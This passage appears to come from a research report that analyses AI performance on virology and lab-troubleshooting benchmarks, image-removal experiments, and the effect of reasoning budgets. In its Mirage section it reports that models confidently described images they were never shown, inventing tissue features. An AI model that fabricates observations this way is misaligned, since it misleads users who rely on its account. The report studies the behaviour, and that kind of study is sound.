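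The *planted errors* may matter more. The correct answer to a ProtocolQA question is whatever the question writer changed, rather than the cause of a real failed experiment. Suppose the writer took the bacterial protocol from earlier, lengthened the heat shock from under a minute to ten minutes, and reported very few colonies. "Use more DNA" would be reasonable advice, but it would miss the planted error. To find that error, the reader has to check each step against normal practice. A scientist who performs the procedure every week may notice at once that ten minutes is far too long, while a model may start from the failure and list its usual causes.

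Results on *BioLP-Bench*, another text-only test in Meta's report, offer some support for this idea. The model must find the one mistake in a protocol that would make the experiment fail, describe it in its own words, and ignore harmless changes. The best of the four models in Meta's report, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25%, compared with 41% to 48% on the three SecureBio tests. All four models did worst on BioLP-Bench. Without a human baseline, though, these results do not show whether the test is especially hard for models or also hard for people.

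TroubleshootingBench weakens that argument because its errors are also planted. Its protocols are unpublished and its errors are subtler than ProtocolQA's, which probably made the test harder for the scientists. The expert threshold is 17.6 points lower on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, while GPT-5.5's score is 6.8 points higher. GPT-5.5 therefore goes from 17 points below the threshold to 8 points above it, and the lower threshold accounts for almost three-quarters of the change. GPT-5.5 trails on ProtocolQA mainly because scientists do well there. They may know the common protocols by heart, and egregious errors in a familiar protocol are easy to spot.

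This calculation assumes that the two thresholds measure the same thing, which is uncertain because OpenAI has described the expert baseline in two incompatible ways. In April 2026, it called the 54% a "consensus expert baseline", and in July it called the same number the 80th percentile of expert performance. If OpenAI pooled the experts' answers, as it did for its tacit-knowledge test, the 54% is the joint score of 19 scientists, and possibly none of them reached it alone. If the 54% is an 80th percentile, about four of the 19 beat it on their own.

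Comparing a panel's consensus with a model's single attempt would make the model look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would use the model's most common answer over many attempts. OpenAI does this for the tacit-knowledge test, with 32 attempts, but scores ProtocolQA on single attempts. Even against individual scientists, however, the models would not be ahead, because the median scientist working alone scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5.

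On ProtocolQA, GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses far more computation per question than GPT-5.5, scored 36.7%, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which had extra biology training, scored 36.4%. Both scores were within a point of GPT-5.5's, although both models did better than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench. A strict answer key could be limiting all three models' scores, or spotting a planted error could depend on an ability that neither extra computation nor extra biology training improved. Sol's 43.5% suggests that any ceiling is somewhat higher than 37%, though with 108 questions the increase could be due to chance.

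Models have therefore overtaken experts at only some kinds of troubleshooting. They are well ahead on specialised questions where few people have relevant experience, but a good scientist is still better on ProtocolQA, which uses common protocols with a conspicuous mistake. Poor image perception can't explain this gap, because ProtocolQA's questions contain no images.

### The size of the gains without images

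Beating experts doesn't show how much models have improved over time, but open-weight models allow a rough comparison of older and newer ones. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, on three text-only tests. Reflection published scores for newer models on the same tests in November 2026.

| | gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Best of Reflection's 13 models, 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
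| VCT, text-only questions | 40.7% | 56.4% | 15.7 points |
| MBCT | 47.4% | 59.3% | 11.9 points |
| HPCT | 48.1% | 61% | 12.9 points |

The comparison is imperfect because Reflection used the revised VCT, and the HPCT may also have changed between the two evaluations. Picking the best of 13 models also favours the newer group, because the winner on each test probably had some luck. The MBCT gives the cleanest comparison, since both companies used 200 questions. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 21 points. Meta and Reflection ran the same kind of test in different set-ups, but a gain of zero is unlikely.

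These differences are about as large as the 14-point rise from o3 to Astra on the full VCT, where two-thirds of the questions have an image. Better knowledge and reasoning could therefore have produced a rise of that size even if models had not improved at reading photographs. Models can reach expert-level scores on questions without images, and their scores on those questions have kept rising.

But the improvement on image questions may have had a different mix of causes. Suppose better knowledge and reasoning added 14 points on text questions but only 8 on image questions, because models often misread the photographs and then reasoned from the wrong observations. If the score on image questions also rose by 14 points, better perception, alone or in combination with better reasoning, must have added the other 6. The text-only scores would be the same if perception had contributed nothing.

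## Experiments that take the image away

Measuring how much a photograph or figure helps a model requires asking the same questions with the image removed. None of the VCT scores described so far comes from such a test, because evaluators either gave models the 221 image questions with their images or left those questions out. The closest experiments use microscope images and medical scans, and models often kept much of their score when those images were removed.

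### Not needed, not used or misread

The earlier plate example illustrates several reasons why a picture can make little difference to a score. A student's photograph shows a bare plate next to a control plate full of colonies. Both lids say "Amp", but her plasmid protects bacteria only against kanamycin.

The image is *not needed* if the text contains enough information to answer the question, as it would if the student had typed what the photograph shows. An image-removal test detects this because the score stays well above chance without the image.

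The image is *not used* if the model would have given the same answer whatever the photograph showed. An evaluator can test for this by swapping in a picture that changes the correct answer, such as one where the lid of the bare plate is labeled "Kan". The antibiotic then matches the plasmid, so the student should look for another cause, such as too little DNA. A model that keeps blaming the antibiotic over many such swaps is probably not relying on the pictures.

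The image is *misread* if the model relies on it but gets it wrong, such as by reading "Amp" as "Kan". The best check is to replace the photograph with an accurate written description and see whether the answer improves. Experts can also look for false statements about the picture in the model's explanation. This is easier but less certain, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

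### Microscopy questions without the micrographs

In *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) ran the image-removal test closest to laboratory troubleshooting. The benchmark has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, based on questions and answers that 12 biologists wrote. The questions ask what is unusual in an image, what might explain it and which experiment to do next. Some concern technical faults. In one, the odd round shapes in an electron micrograph of a neuron are ice that formed during sample preparation.

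A language model first turned the biologists' long answers into multiple-choice options, but these gave away so much that GPT-4o scored 93% without seeing any images. The developers therefore built RefineBot, a program in which one model answers a question without its image and explains how it did so. A second model then rewrites the question so that the same method no longer works. In the ice question, RefineBot changed "eye-ball" shapes to "spherical" ones and wrote more plausible wrong options.

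RefineBot made the test much harder, cutting the score of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, from 81.6% to 52.8%. Removing the images still lowered models' scores by only a few points.

| | With images | Without images | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 52.8% | 49.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.1% | 47.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.2% | 44.2% | 34.3% |
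| Random guessing | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

Biologists who had the images, internet access and three minutes per question scored 50.3%, so o1 nearly matched them without the images. In the last column, the models saw neither the image nor the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored twice what random guessing would, from the wording of the options alone.

The small drop in accuracy when images were removed doesn't show that microscopy questions can be answered without them. Burgess and colleagues point out that removing images reveals little about the questions a model gets wrong with or without the image, and here those made up about half. The models may have answered the easy half from the text and misread the images in the rest, which would produce a small drop just as irrelevant images would.

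### The Mirage study

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tried the same thing in *Mirage* with newer models and more benchmarks. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks: MicroVQA, a radiology test (VQA-RAD), a general medical test (MedXpertQA-MM), a test of academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) and two tests about videos. Each model answered every question twice with the same prompt, once with the pictures and once without. The prompt didn't mention that the pictures were missing, and for MicroVQA it still included the instruction to answer "based on the microscopy image".

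On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks tended to be at the upper end.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 further questions about images that they never supplied, such as which tissue a slide showed. On average, the models they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time instead of saying that there wasn't one. GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each listed the features one would expect to see. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. Because models do this, a detailed description of a photograph in a chain of thought is not evidence that the model used the photograph.

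The wording of the prompt also affects the result. In a follow-up test, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had a picture, but not when it guesses openly. A model may also just become more cautious when told to guess. Either way, image-removal scores from studies with different prompts are only roughly comparable.

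To test how well a model could score using hidden patterns alone, the researchers trained a small text-only one on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned regularities in the benchmark's questions, so its score isn't evidence that radiologists can do without X-rays.

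### How much of the score is really left

The "share of accuracy kept" is the score without images divided by the score with them. It exaggerates what models can do without images, because guessing earns points. VQA-RAD, for instance, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would keep about 50/75, or 67%, of its accuracy, even if the text gave no clues to the answers.

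Subtracting the chance score c from both numbers fixes this:

corrected share kept = (score without images − c) / (score with images − c)

On MicroVQA, where c is 22%, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% (456 of 1,042 questions) without them. It kept 43.8/61.5, or 71%, of its raw accuracy, and (43.8 − 22)/(61.5 − 22), or 55%, after the correction.

| MicroVQA | With images | Without images | Share kept | Corrected share kept |
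|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, tested by Burgess and colleagues | 52.8% | 49.2% | 93% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 22% |

Two of the newer models therefore kept a little over half of their above-chance performance, and Gemini 3 Pro kept about a fifth. At least for microscopy, that is much less than you would expect from the headline figure of 70% to 80%.

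Gemini 3 Pro's results also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that every model scored more without images on every benchmark than it gained from having them. Without images, it scored 32.1% on MicroVQA and 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and having them added 36.7 and 39.9 points. The counts behind these figures appear in a later part of the paper, so they may come from a different run. Even if the claim held, it would mean little, because a model that scores 25% by guessing on a four-option test and 49% with images would satisfy it.

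The most interesting comparison for explaining why scores rose is between the two Gemini models, because the researchers gave both the same prompts. The newer model scored 5.3 points higher than the older one with images but 12.8 points lower without them. Images added 36.7 points to the newer model's score and 18.6 to the older one's, an interaction of about 18 points by the formula given earlier. Taken at face value, better use of images accounts for more than the entire 5.3-point gain.

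Gemini 3 Pro's score without images could also have dropped for a reason unrelated to perception. A model gets no credit for a question if it points out the missing picture instead of choosing an option, and Gemini 3 Pro may have done this more often than its predecessor. The comparison is suggestive evidence that newer models get more out of laboratory images, but it would be much stronger if the models had answered every question in both conditions.

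Asadi and colleagues also tried to build a version of MicroVQA that measures only visual ability. They discarded every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model answered correctly without its image, which left 240. Even with the images, the three models scored only 15% to 23% on these, about the same as chance. On the 802 discarded questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images works out at about 75%.

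The number of discarded questions overstates how many were flawed. If three models each guessed correctly 22% of the time, and their guesses were independent, at least one would be right on 53% of questions (1 − 0.78³), so the filter would discard about half of a perfect test. It would also probably keep questions with wrong answer keys, because the models are unlikely to give the answer marked correct. Still, the low scores on the remaining 240 questions suggest that these models struggled to answer from the picture when the text did not help.

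### Questions that clinicians said need the image

Researchers can respond to such results by having people pick out the questions that require a picture. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with diagnostic questions from a medical benchmark called NEJM. Clinicians agreed that 175 of them could not be answered without the image. The researchers also made sure that the text contained no clues, and some questions were little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

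| 175 questions that need the image | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% |

Most models still scored well above chance without the images. A score near 38% on 175 questions has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so luck can't explain the result. GPT-4o was an exception. It scored just 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which was arguably the best behavior of any model.

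The researchers then replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions to find out where the extra points came from. GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, exactly chance, while its score with images rose to 90.9%, so the original options must have helped the model guess. Gu and colleagues suggest that models rely on how common a diagnosis is, or on combinations of questions and options that they memorised in training, since many of the questions are online. Question writers may also give the answer away by choosing wrong options that resemble it.

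The clinicians' judgement and the models' scores are compatible, because a model can score above 20% on these multiple-choice questions without the picture that a doctor needs to make the diagnosis. Without the images, GPT-5 kept 38% of its performance on these questions, after correcting for chance.

The researchers also removed images from the whole NEJM set and from a similar set called JAMA. GPT-5's score fell 13 points on NEJM but only 4 on JAMA, so how much a model seems to rely on images can depend on who wrote the questions.

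### Swapping the image for another one

Models react to a missing image in ways that have little to do with how they use a real one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. Without an X-ray, Google's Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions. When shown a photograph of a cat instead, the models that normally used the X-rays answered "No" whenever they answered. Those answers counted as correct for every patient without the finding.

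Swaps avoid this problem because the model always gets a real X-ray. For each question a model had answered correctly, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In a *same-label swap*, both patients have the finding or both lack it, so the correct answer stays the same. In an *opposite-label swap*, only one of them has the finding, so the correct answer reverses. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all of its answers after same-label swaps and change all of them after opposite-label swaps.

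| | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | about 31 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | about 30 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | about 23 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | about 1 point |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered "Yes" to every question. Mistral's model changed some answers, but about as often when it should have kept them as when it should have changed them. The other three models' answers tended to follow the new patient's condition, so they were using the X-rays. But when the correct answer reversed, they still kept about half of the answers that had been correct before, either because they relied too little on the image or because they misread the new one.

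Accuracy scores alone would not have shown most of this. A text-only medical model, which received no X-rays, scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral's model. On a subset where every patient had the finding in question, it scored 91.8%, mainly by answering "Yes". Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

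All of these systems are open-weight, and stronger models may behave differently. Gu and colleagues tried swaps on GPT-5, using 40 questions for which they found a new image that matched one of the wrong options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take the drop as a sign that models depend on learned pairings of images and answers, though some of it may also have come from new images that were harder to interpret, as they acknowledge. GPT-5 must still have used the new images to get about half of the questions right, because a model that ignored them would have kept its old answers, which were now wrong, and scored close to zero.

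### Does reinforcement learning weaken the use of images?

Reinforcement learning could reward a model for ignoring the picture if the wording of the questions often gives the answer away. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested for this effect in three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model: one with no medical training, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical text, and one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions from four medical benchmarks three times, once with the correct image, once with a plain gray image and once with a randomly chosen image.

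| | Accuracy with correct image | Answers that changed with a random image |
|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on text | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on images and text | 58.8% | 39.8% |

Training with images raised accuracy by nine questions out of 400, which could be chance. It also made answers less sensitive to the image, by 34 questions, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Reinforcement learning on text alone did not have this effect, so reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the cause.

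The developers had used questions from one of the benchmarks, PMC-VQA, to train the version that learned from images. On 100 test questions from PMC-VQA, that version had an accuracy of 57% with the correct images, and the untrained version had 50%. With gray images, the trained version scored 48% and the untrained version 29%. Training therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points with gray images but only 7 with the correct ones, which suggests that the model had learned patterns in the wording of PMC-VQA's questions.

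Zafar and colleagues, however, overstate their result when they conclude that the model ignored the image entirely in the 60% of answers that stayed the same. If the question is whether a liver looks normal and the random replacement shows another normal liver, a model that uses the image correctly should give the same answer. This is why Lotfinia and colleagues separated same-label swaps from opposite-label ones. The experiment by Zafar and colleagues also involved a single small model, so it shows that such training can weaken the use of images but doesn't show that this happened in the leading reasoning models.

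### What carries over to troubleshooting questions

Models can probably also answer some of the VCT's image questions without the image, because the scenario or the listed statements may contain hints. SecureBio's filter removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching, but not those that a model could answer from the text alone. Models have also had more chance to memorise public benchmarks such as MicroVQA than questions that developers keep out of training.

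The size of the effect won't carry over, because the VCT's all-or-nothing marking can turn a small loss of accuracy per statement into a large drop in score. On questions with seven statements, if losing the image cut a model's accuracy per statement from 92% to 88%, its expected score would fall from 56% to 41%.

Comparing an older and a newer model would take four runs on the 221 image questions, one with images and one without for each model. Two more runs, with written descriptions in place of the images, would show how much misreading the images lowers each model's score. LABBench2's figure questions can't substitute for these runs, because leaving out the figure turns them into a test of search.

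### How often models still misread pictures

Even if models can do without many images, misreading the rest could still limit them. Burgess and colleagues had three biomedical experts review 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers on MicroVQA, spending at least 45 minutes on each. Half were mainly perception errors, 30% were gaps in knowledge, and 13% came from applying a general principle where it did not fit. In one case, the model mistook clumps called stress granules for ribosomes, which are smaller and more regular in shape. Better perception would have fixed that mistake, but it would not have helped in another case, where the model correctly described where a protein was in the cell without knowing enough about the protein to infer what it did there.

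With 30 answers, the true share of perception errors could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The model also dates from 2024. Newer models still have difficulty with scientific images, according to *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test by the independent AI-evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It has 161 tasks about evidence in scientific images, and models can run code and use tools to inspect the images. In November 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 tasks (64%) correctly on all three tries, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101.

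Using tools more often did not reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored almost the same, 60% against 59%. These overall scores don't distinguish misreading an image from misinterpreting it, so they can't show that perception caused the errors.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating perception because its questions require almost no expertise. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, some with images and some without, and 18 models took it. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer four related questions correctly on every one of four tries, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less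 with visual perception than with text and symbols.

That is good evidence that reasoning can't easily make up for a detail the model missed. The 73% depends on how the researchers chose the questions. An initial question entered the test only if at least one of five models failed it in mid-2026, so the test over-represents whatever those models were bad at. Reading a faint band on a gel also takes training, unlike counting mugs.

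Models are particularly weak at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, no model tested scored above 27.5% on counting. This could matter for a question that depends on the number of colonies on a plate. It would matter less for the student's photograph, where the model had to notice only that one of the two plates was bare.

The share of failures that researchers attribute to perception depends on how they classify mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which covers intuitive judgements about everyday scenes, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and 41% to inferring what the picture does not show directly. *VRIQ* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, attributes 56% to perception alone and 43% to perception and reasoning together. Perception is involved in most failures on both tests, but neither uses laboratory images.

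Most of these results concern the errors that models still make, which may have different causes from the improvements so far. *TuringSpace* (2026) compares a weaker and a stronger model more directly, on puzzles that require understanding a three-dimensional scene. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed 97. Astra did better mainly because it misread the screen less often, which accounted for 39 of the 56 fewer failures, or 70%.

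*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) suggests the same. It estimates how much error would remain in five series of models if they became much larger and processed images in much finer detail. On perception questions, the estimated error fell to nearly zero in 72% of cases, compared with 53% on reasoning questions. The difference comes from a minority of question types on which the models stop improving. If the same is true of laboratory images, models may have gained a lot from better perception since 2024, even though misreading images still causes many of their mistakes.

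## Reasoning models against earlier models, and long reasoning against short

A model that reads a photograph correctly still has to work out what went wrong. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in autumn 2024. If they were the reason AI overtook virologists, earlier models should have scored below the experts.

### The first model to pass the median expert

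According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert on the VCT was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model that Google released in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a non-reasoning model, did better than three-quarters of the experts. SecureBio concludes that reasoning models did not give AI its lead over the experts, although the lead has grown since reasoning models arrived.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that every model tested on SecureBio's 350 virology questions beat the human average of 40% in the single-select format. These models included GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from May 2024.

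Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and SecureBio measured its score later. SecureBio recruited some of its question writers at a virology conference that June, so the original model can't have seen the finished questions in training. But Google updated the model later that year. If SecureBio tested an updated version, models may have passed the median expert some months after February.

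The result also does not show that models beat experts without any reasoning. "Reasoning model" describes how developers trained a model. An ordinary model will also write out intermediate steps if the user asks it to (step-by-step prompting), and it may do so unasked on a hard question. Gemini 1.5 Pro was not trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, but it could have reasoned briefly before it picked its statements.

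### How much of the lead came later

SecureBio's own measurements give a rough idea of how the lead has grown.

| | Reasoning model? | VCT score | Implied error per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | No | 33.6% | 14.4% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Yes | 43.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | 57.8% | 7.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, scored 11.5 points above the experts' average, about a third of the 35.7-point lead that Astra holds today.

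The share is larger in the last column, which again assumes, for simplicity, that each question has seven statements, all judged with equal accuracy. Between the experts and Astra, the error per statement falls by 11.9 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for 5 of them, or about two-fifths. The shares differ because the marking is all-or-nothing, which makes recent progress look faster than it is. When a model judges 81% of statements correctly, one more point of accuracy adds about 2 points to its score, but at 92% it adds about 4.

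The rest of the lead came with reasoning models, but reasoning may not have caused all of it, because models without reasoning would presumably have kept improving over those two years.

### What else changed between models

The 10-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 is too large to be luck, because its standard error would be only about 3.8 points even if the two models had answered separate sets of questions. Of all the rises, it also looks most like an effect of reasoning, since the two models are only six months apart.

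But the models come from different companies, which trained them on different data and have not published the models' sizes. OpenAI built o3 to use tools while it reasons, so it can search the web, run code, and crop or transform a picture to inspect part of it. If an evaluator allows such tools, o3 may score higher because it can examine a photograph more closely rather than because it reasons better.

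Meta tested four models on the VCT's text-only questions, so images play no part in the results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, scored 13 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from the same year that does not reason at length. The gap is about two standard errors. It is hard to attribute to size, but it could come from training data. Meta also trained its Code World Model to reason, mainly about programming, but it scored lowest of the four. Reasoning training evidently doesn't help much when a model has little knowledge of virology.

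OpenAI notes that smaller models have less knowledge of the world. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand factual questions, the small model o4-mini answered 20% correctly and the larger o3 answered 49%, although OpenAI released them together and trained both to reason. On the company's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, an older small reasoning model, o3-mini, was the only model in the published chart to fall below 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. This suggests that o3-mini lacked knowledge. Yet o4-mini scored above 63% despite its low SimpleQA score, so a small model can make up for some of what it doesn't know.

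### Ten times the reasoning budget

Comparing two settings of one model avoids most of these problems. GPT-5.5 Pro is, according to OpenAI, the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it uses roughly ten times the computation per question. The card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version with further training in the life sciences, includes OpenAI's scores for all three models.

| | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
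|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, multi-select | 350 | 53.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 108 | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple-choice | 60 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% |

Pro scores 1.6 points higher on virology and 5.5 points higher on TroubleshootingBench, but 0.6 points lower on ProtocolQA. Its lead on the tacit-knowledge test is two questions.

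To judge these differences, it helps to know how often the two models succeed on the same questions. The standard error of a difference between two scores is

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results, question by question. OpenAI has not published r. It would be 0 if success on a question by one model said nothing about success by the other, but two settings of one model should agree much more than that. At r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score.

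| | Pro minus GPT-5.5 | Standard error if r = 0 | Standard error if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +5.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | −0.6 | 6.6 | 4.7 |

None of the differences reaches two standard errors. The gain on TroubleshootingBench would reach two only if r were above about 0.75, which is possible, but the calculation also ignores the grouping of questions by protocol and so understates the standard error. The baseline is uncertain too. If GPT-5.5 outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI later wrote, Pro's lead would shrink to less than 2 points.

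Across the 614 questions in the three tests, Pro's net gain is about 14 questions, or 2.2 points. With r = 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6 points. If each tenfold increase in budget added 2.2 points, matching the 14-point rise from o3 to Astra would take more than a millionfold increase. Even at 6 points, the top of that interval, it would take about a 200-fold increase. Extra computation of this kind is therefore unlikely to be the main source of that rise.

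That conclusion applies only to adding more reasoning to a model that already reasons at length. GPT-5.5 wrote about 48,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer on another of OpenAI's laboratory tests. The first few thousand tokens could matter far more than the next few hundred thousand, but we can't measure the effect of those first few thousand by comparing GPT-5.5 with Pro.

### Why more attempts may add so little

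OpenAI describes the Pro setting as "parallel test time compute", which means that the model works along several lines at once rather than only writing a longer chain of thought. If it then picks the most common answer, the extra work changes the result only on questions where its attempts disagree, and can't correct a mistake that it makes on every attempt.

The margin of ±0.3 points that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.5 on the VCT, from at least ten runs at a very high reasoning setting, gives a hint of how often the model wavers. Suppose that this is the standard error over ten runs, and that each question is either stable or a coin toss. The variance of a coin toss is 0.25, so

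share of coin-toss questions ≈ (0.003² × 10 × 322) / 0.25 ≈ 0.12

On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 gets about 46% of the questions right every time, 42% wrong every time, and the remaining 12% right only some of the time. Voting could then add 6 points at most. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the true share of questions with mixed results might be half as large or three times as large. Still, most failures seem to come from questions the model gets wrong every time.

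Missing knowledge would make a model fail consistently, but so would a photograph it always misreads or a wrong answer key. Consistent failure is therefore stronger evidence against the explanation that the model had too few attempts than for any other explanation.

Extra computation appears to help more on problems that a model can work out from rules. OpenAI has a biochemistry test that includes predicting the products of chemical reactions and tracing how electrons move in them. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% on it, barely more than its predecessor's 31.0%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a larger computation budget, scored 39.3%, a 7-point gain about five times as large as the gain from the new model.

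World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, may be an exception to this pattern. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% (±3.8) and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% (±0.8). The gap is a little under two standard errors, so it may be chance. If it is real, a larger budget helps a model recall or reconstruct obscure facts, and reasoning and knowledge are less separate than the biochemistry result suggests.

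### Extra training in the life sciences

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had extra training on life-science data but reasons at about the same length as GPT-5.5. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored 9.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 and 3.7 points higher than Pro, which had a larger reasoning budget. With r = 0.5, the lead over GPT-5.5 is 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the lead over Pro could easily be chance.

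Rosalind also did better than GPT-5.5 on Labwork Bench, a private OpenAI test in which a model must connect changes to a laboratory protocol with their effects on the experiment. Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Rosalind also used about 5% fewer tokens per answer, so longer reasoning can't explain the improvement.

Rosalind scored 2.5 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the virology questions, a difference within the noise. OpenAI says it did not specifically train Rosalind on virology, and Rosalind's scores did rise on tests of general laboratory work. We would expect this pattern if troubleshooting depends heavily on what a model has learned about a particular field. The ProtocolQA result fits less well, because further training in biology should have helped with its common protocols, but Rosalind did no better there than GPT-5.5.

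Rosalind's results don't prove that new facts caused the gain. "Life-science data" may include worked problems with rewards for correct solutions, which would teach a model how to reason about experiments as well as what reagents do. The subject also may not be the reason for the flat score on the virology questions, since they differ from TroubleshootingBench in format and many include images.

Refusals may explain some of Rosalind's advantage, because OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. They would explain all of it if GPT-5.5 had refused 17% of TroubleshootingBench and would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, since its score without refusals would then have been 44.1 / 0.83, or about 53%. A rate that high seems unlikely, because SecureBio saw no refusals from GPT-5.5 on the VCT and a rate of 4.9% on World Class Bio, which has open-ended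 answers like TroubleshootingBench. At 4.9%, refusals would account for about 2 of the 9 points.

OpenAI could split the TroubleshootingBench scores by field to check whether Rosalind improved because it refused less or because it had new knowledge. The gains in virology, where models are most cautious, should be the largest of any field if it refused less and the smallest if it had new knowledge.

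### Turning reasoning down or off

The most direct test of reasoning would switch it off in one model and change nothing else, but developers don't always allow that. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents work together, compares high reasoning with low in Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google offers no way to disable it. At the low setting, the model still wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning per step. The researchers could switch reasoning off completely in Gemma, Google's open-weight model.

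Evaluators who test a model only at high reasoning effort can't tell how much worse it would do at a lower level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced curves that show performance at different levels of effort, though its written results still give only the best scores.

GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI deploys at low reasoning effort, allows a partial comparison of short and long reasoning. It beat the experts' score of 22.1% on the virology questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). On TroubleshootingBench, it scored below the 36.4% expert threshold, more than 7.7 points behind GPT-5.5's 44.1%. Perhaps a model can recognise correct statements in a list with little reasoning but needs more to diagnose problems in an unfamiliar protocol in its own words.

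However, Instant is also a weaker model. In cybersecurity tests, it scored below GPT-5.5 even when OpenAI raised Instant's effort to a very high level, so some of its deficit on TroubleshootingBench is probably unrelated to effort. OpenAI does not state which effort level it used for the biology tests.

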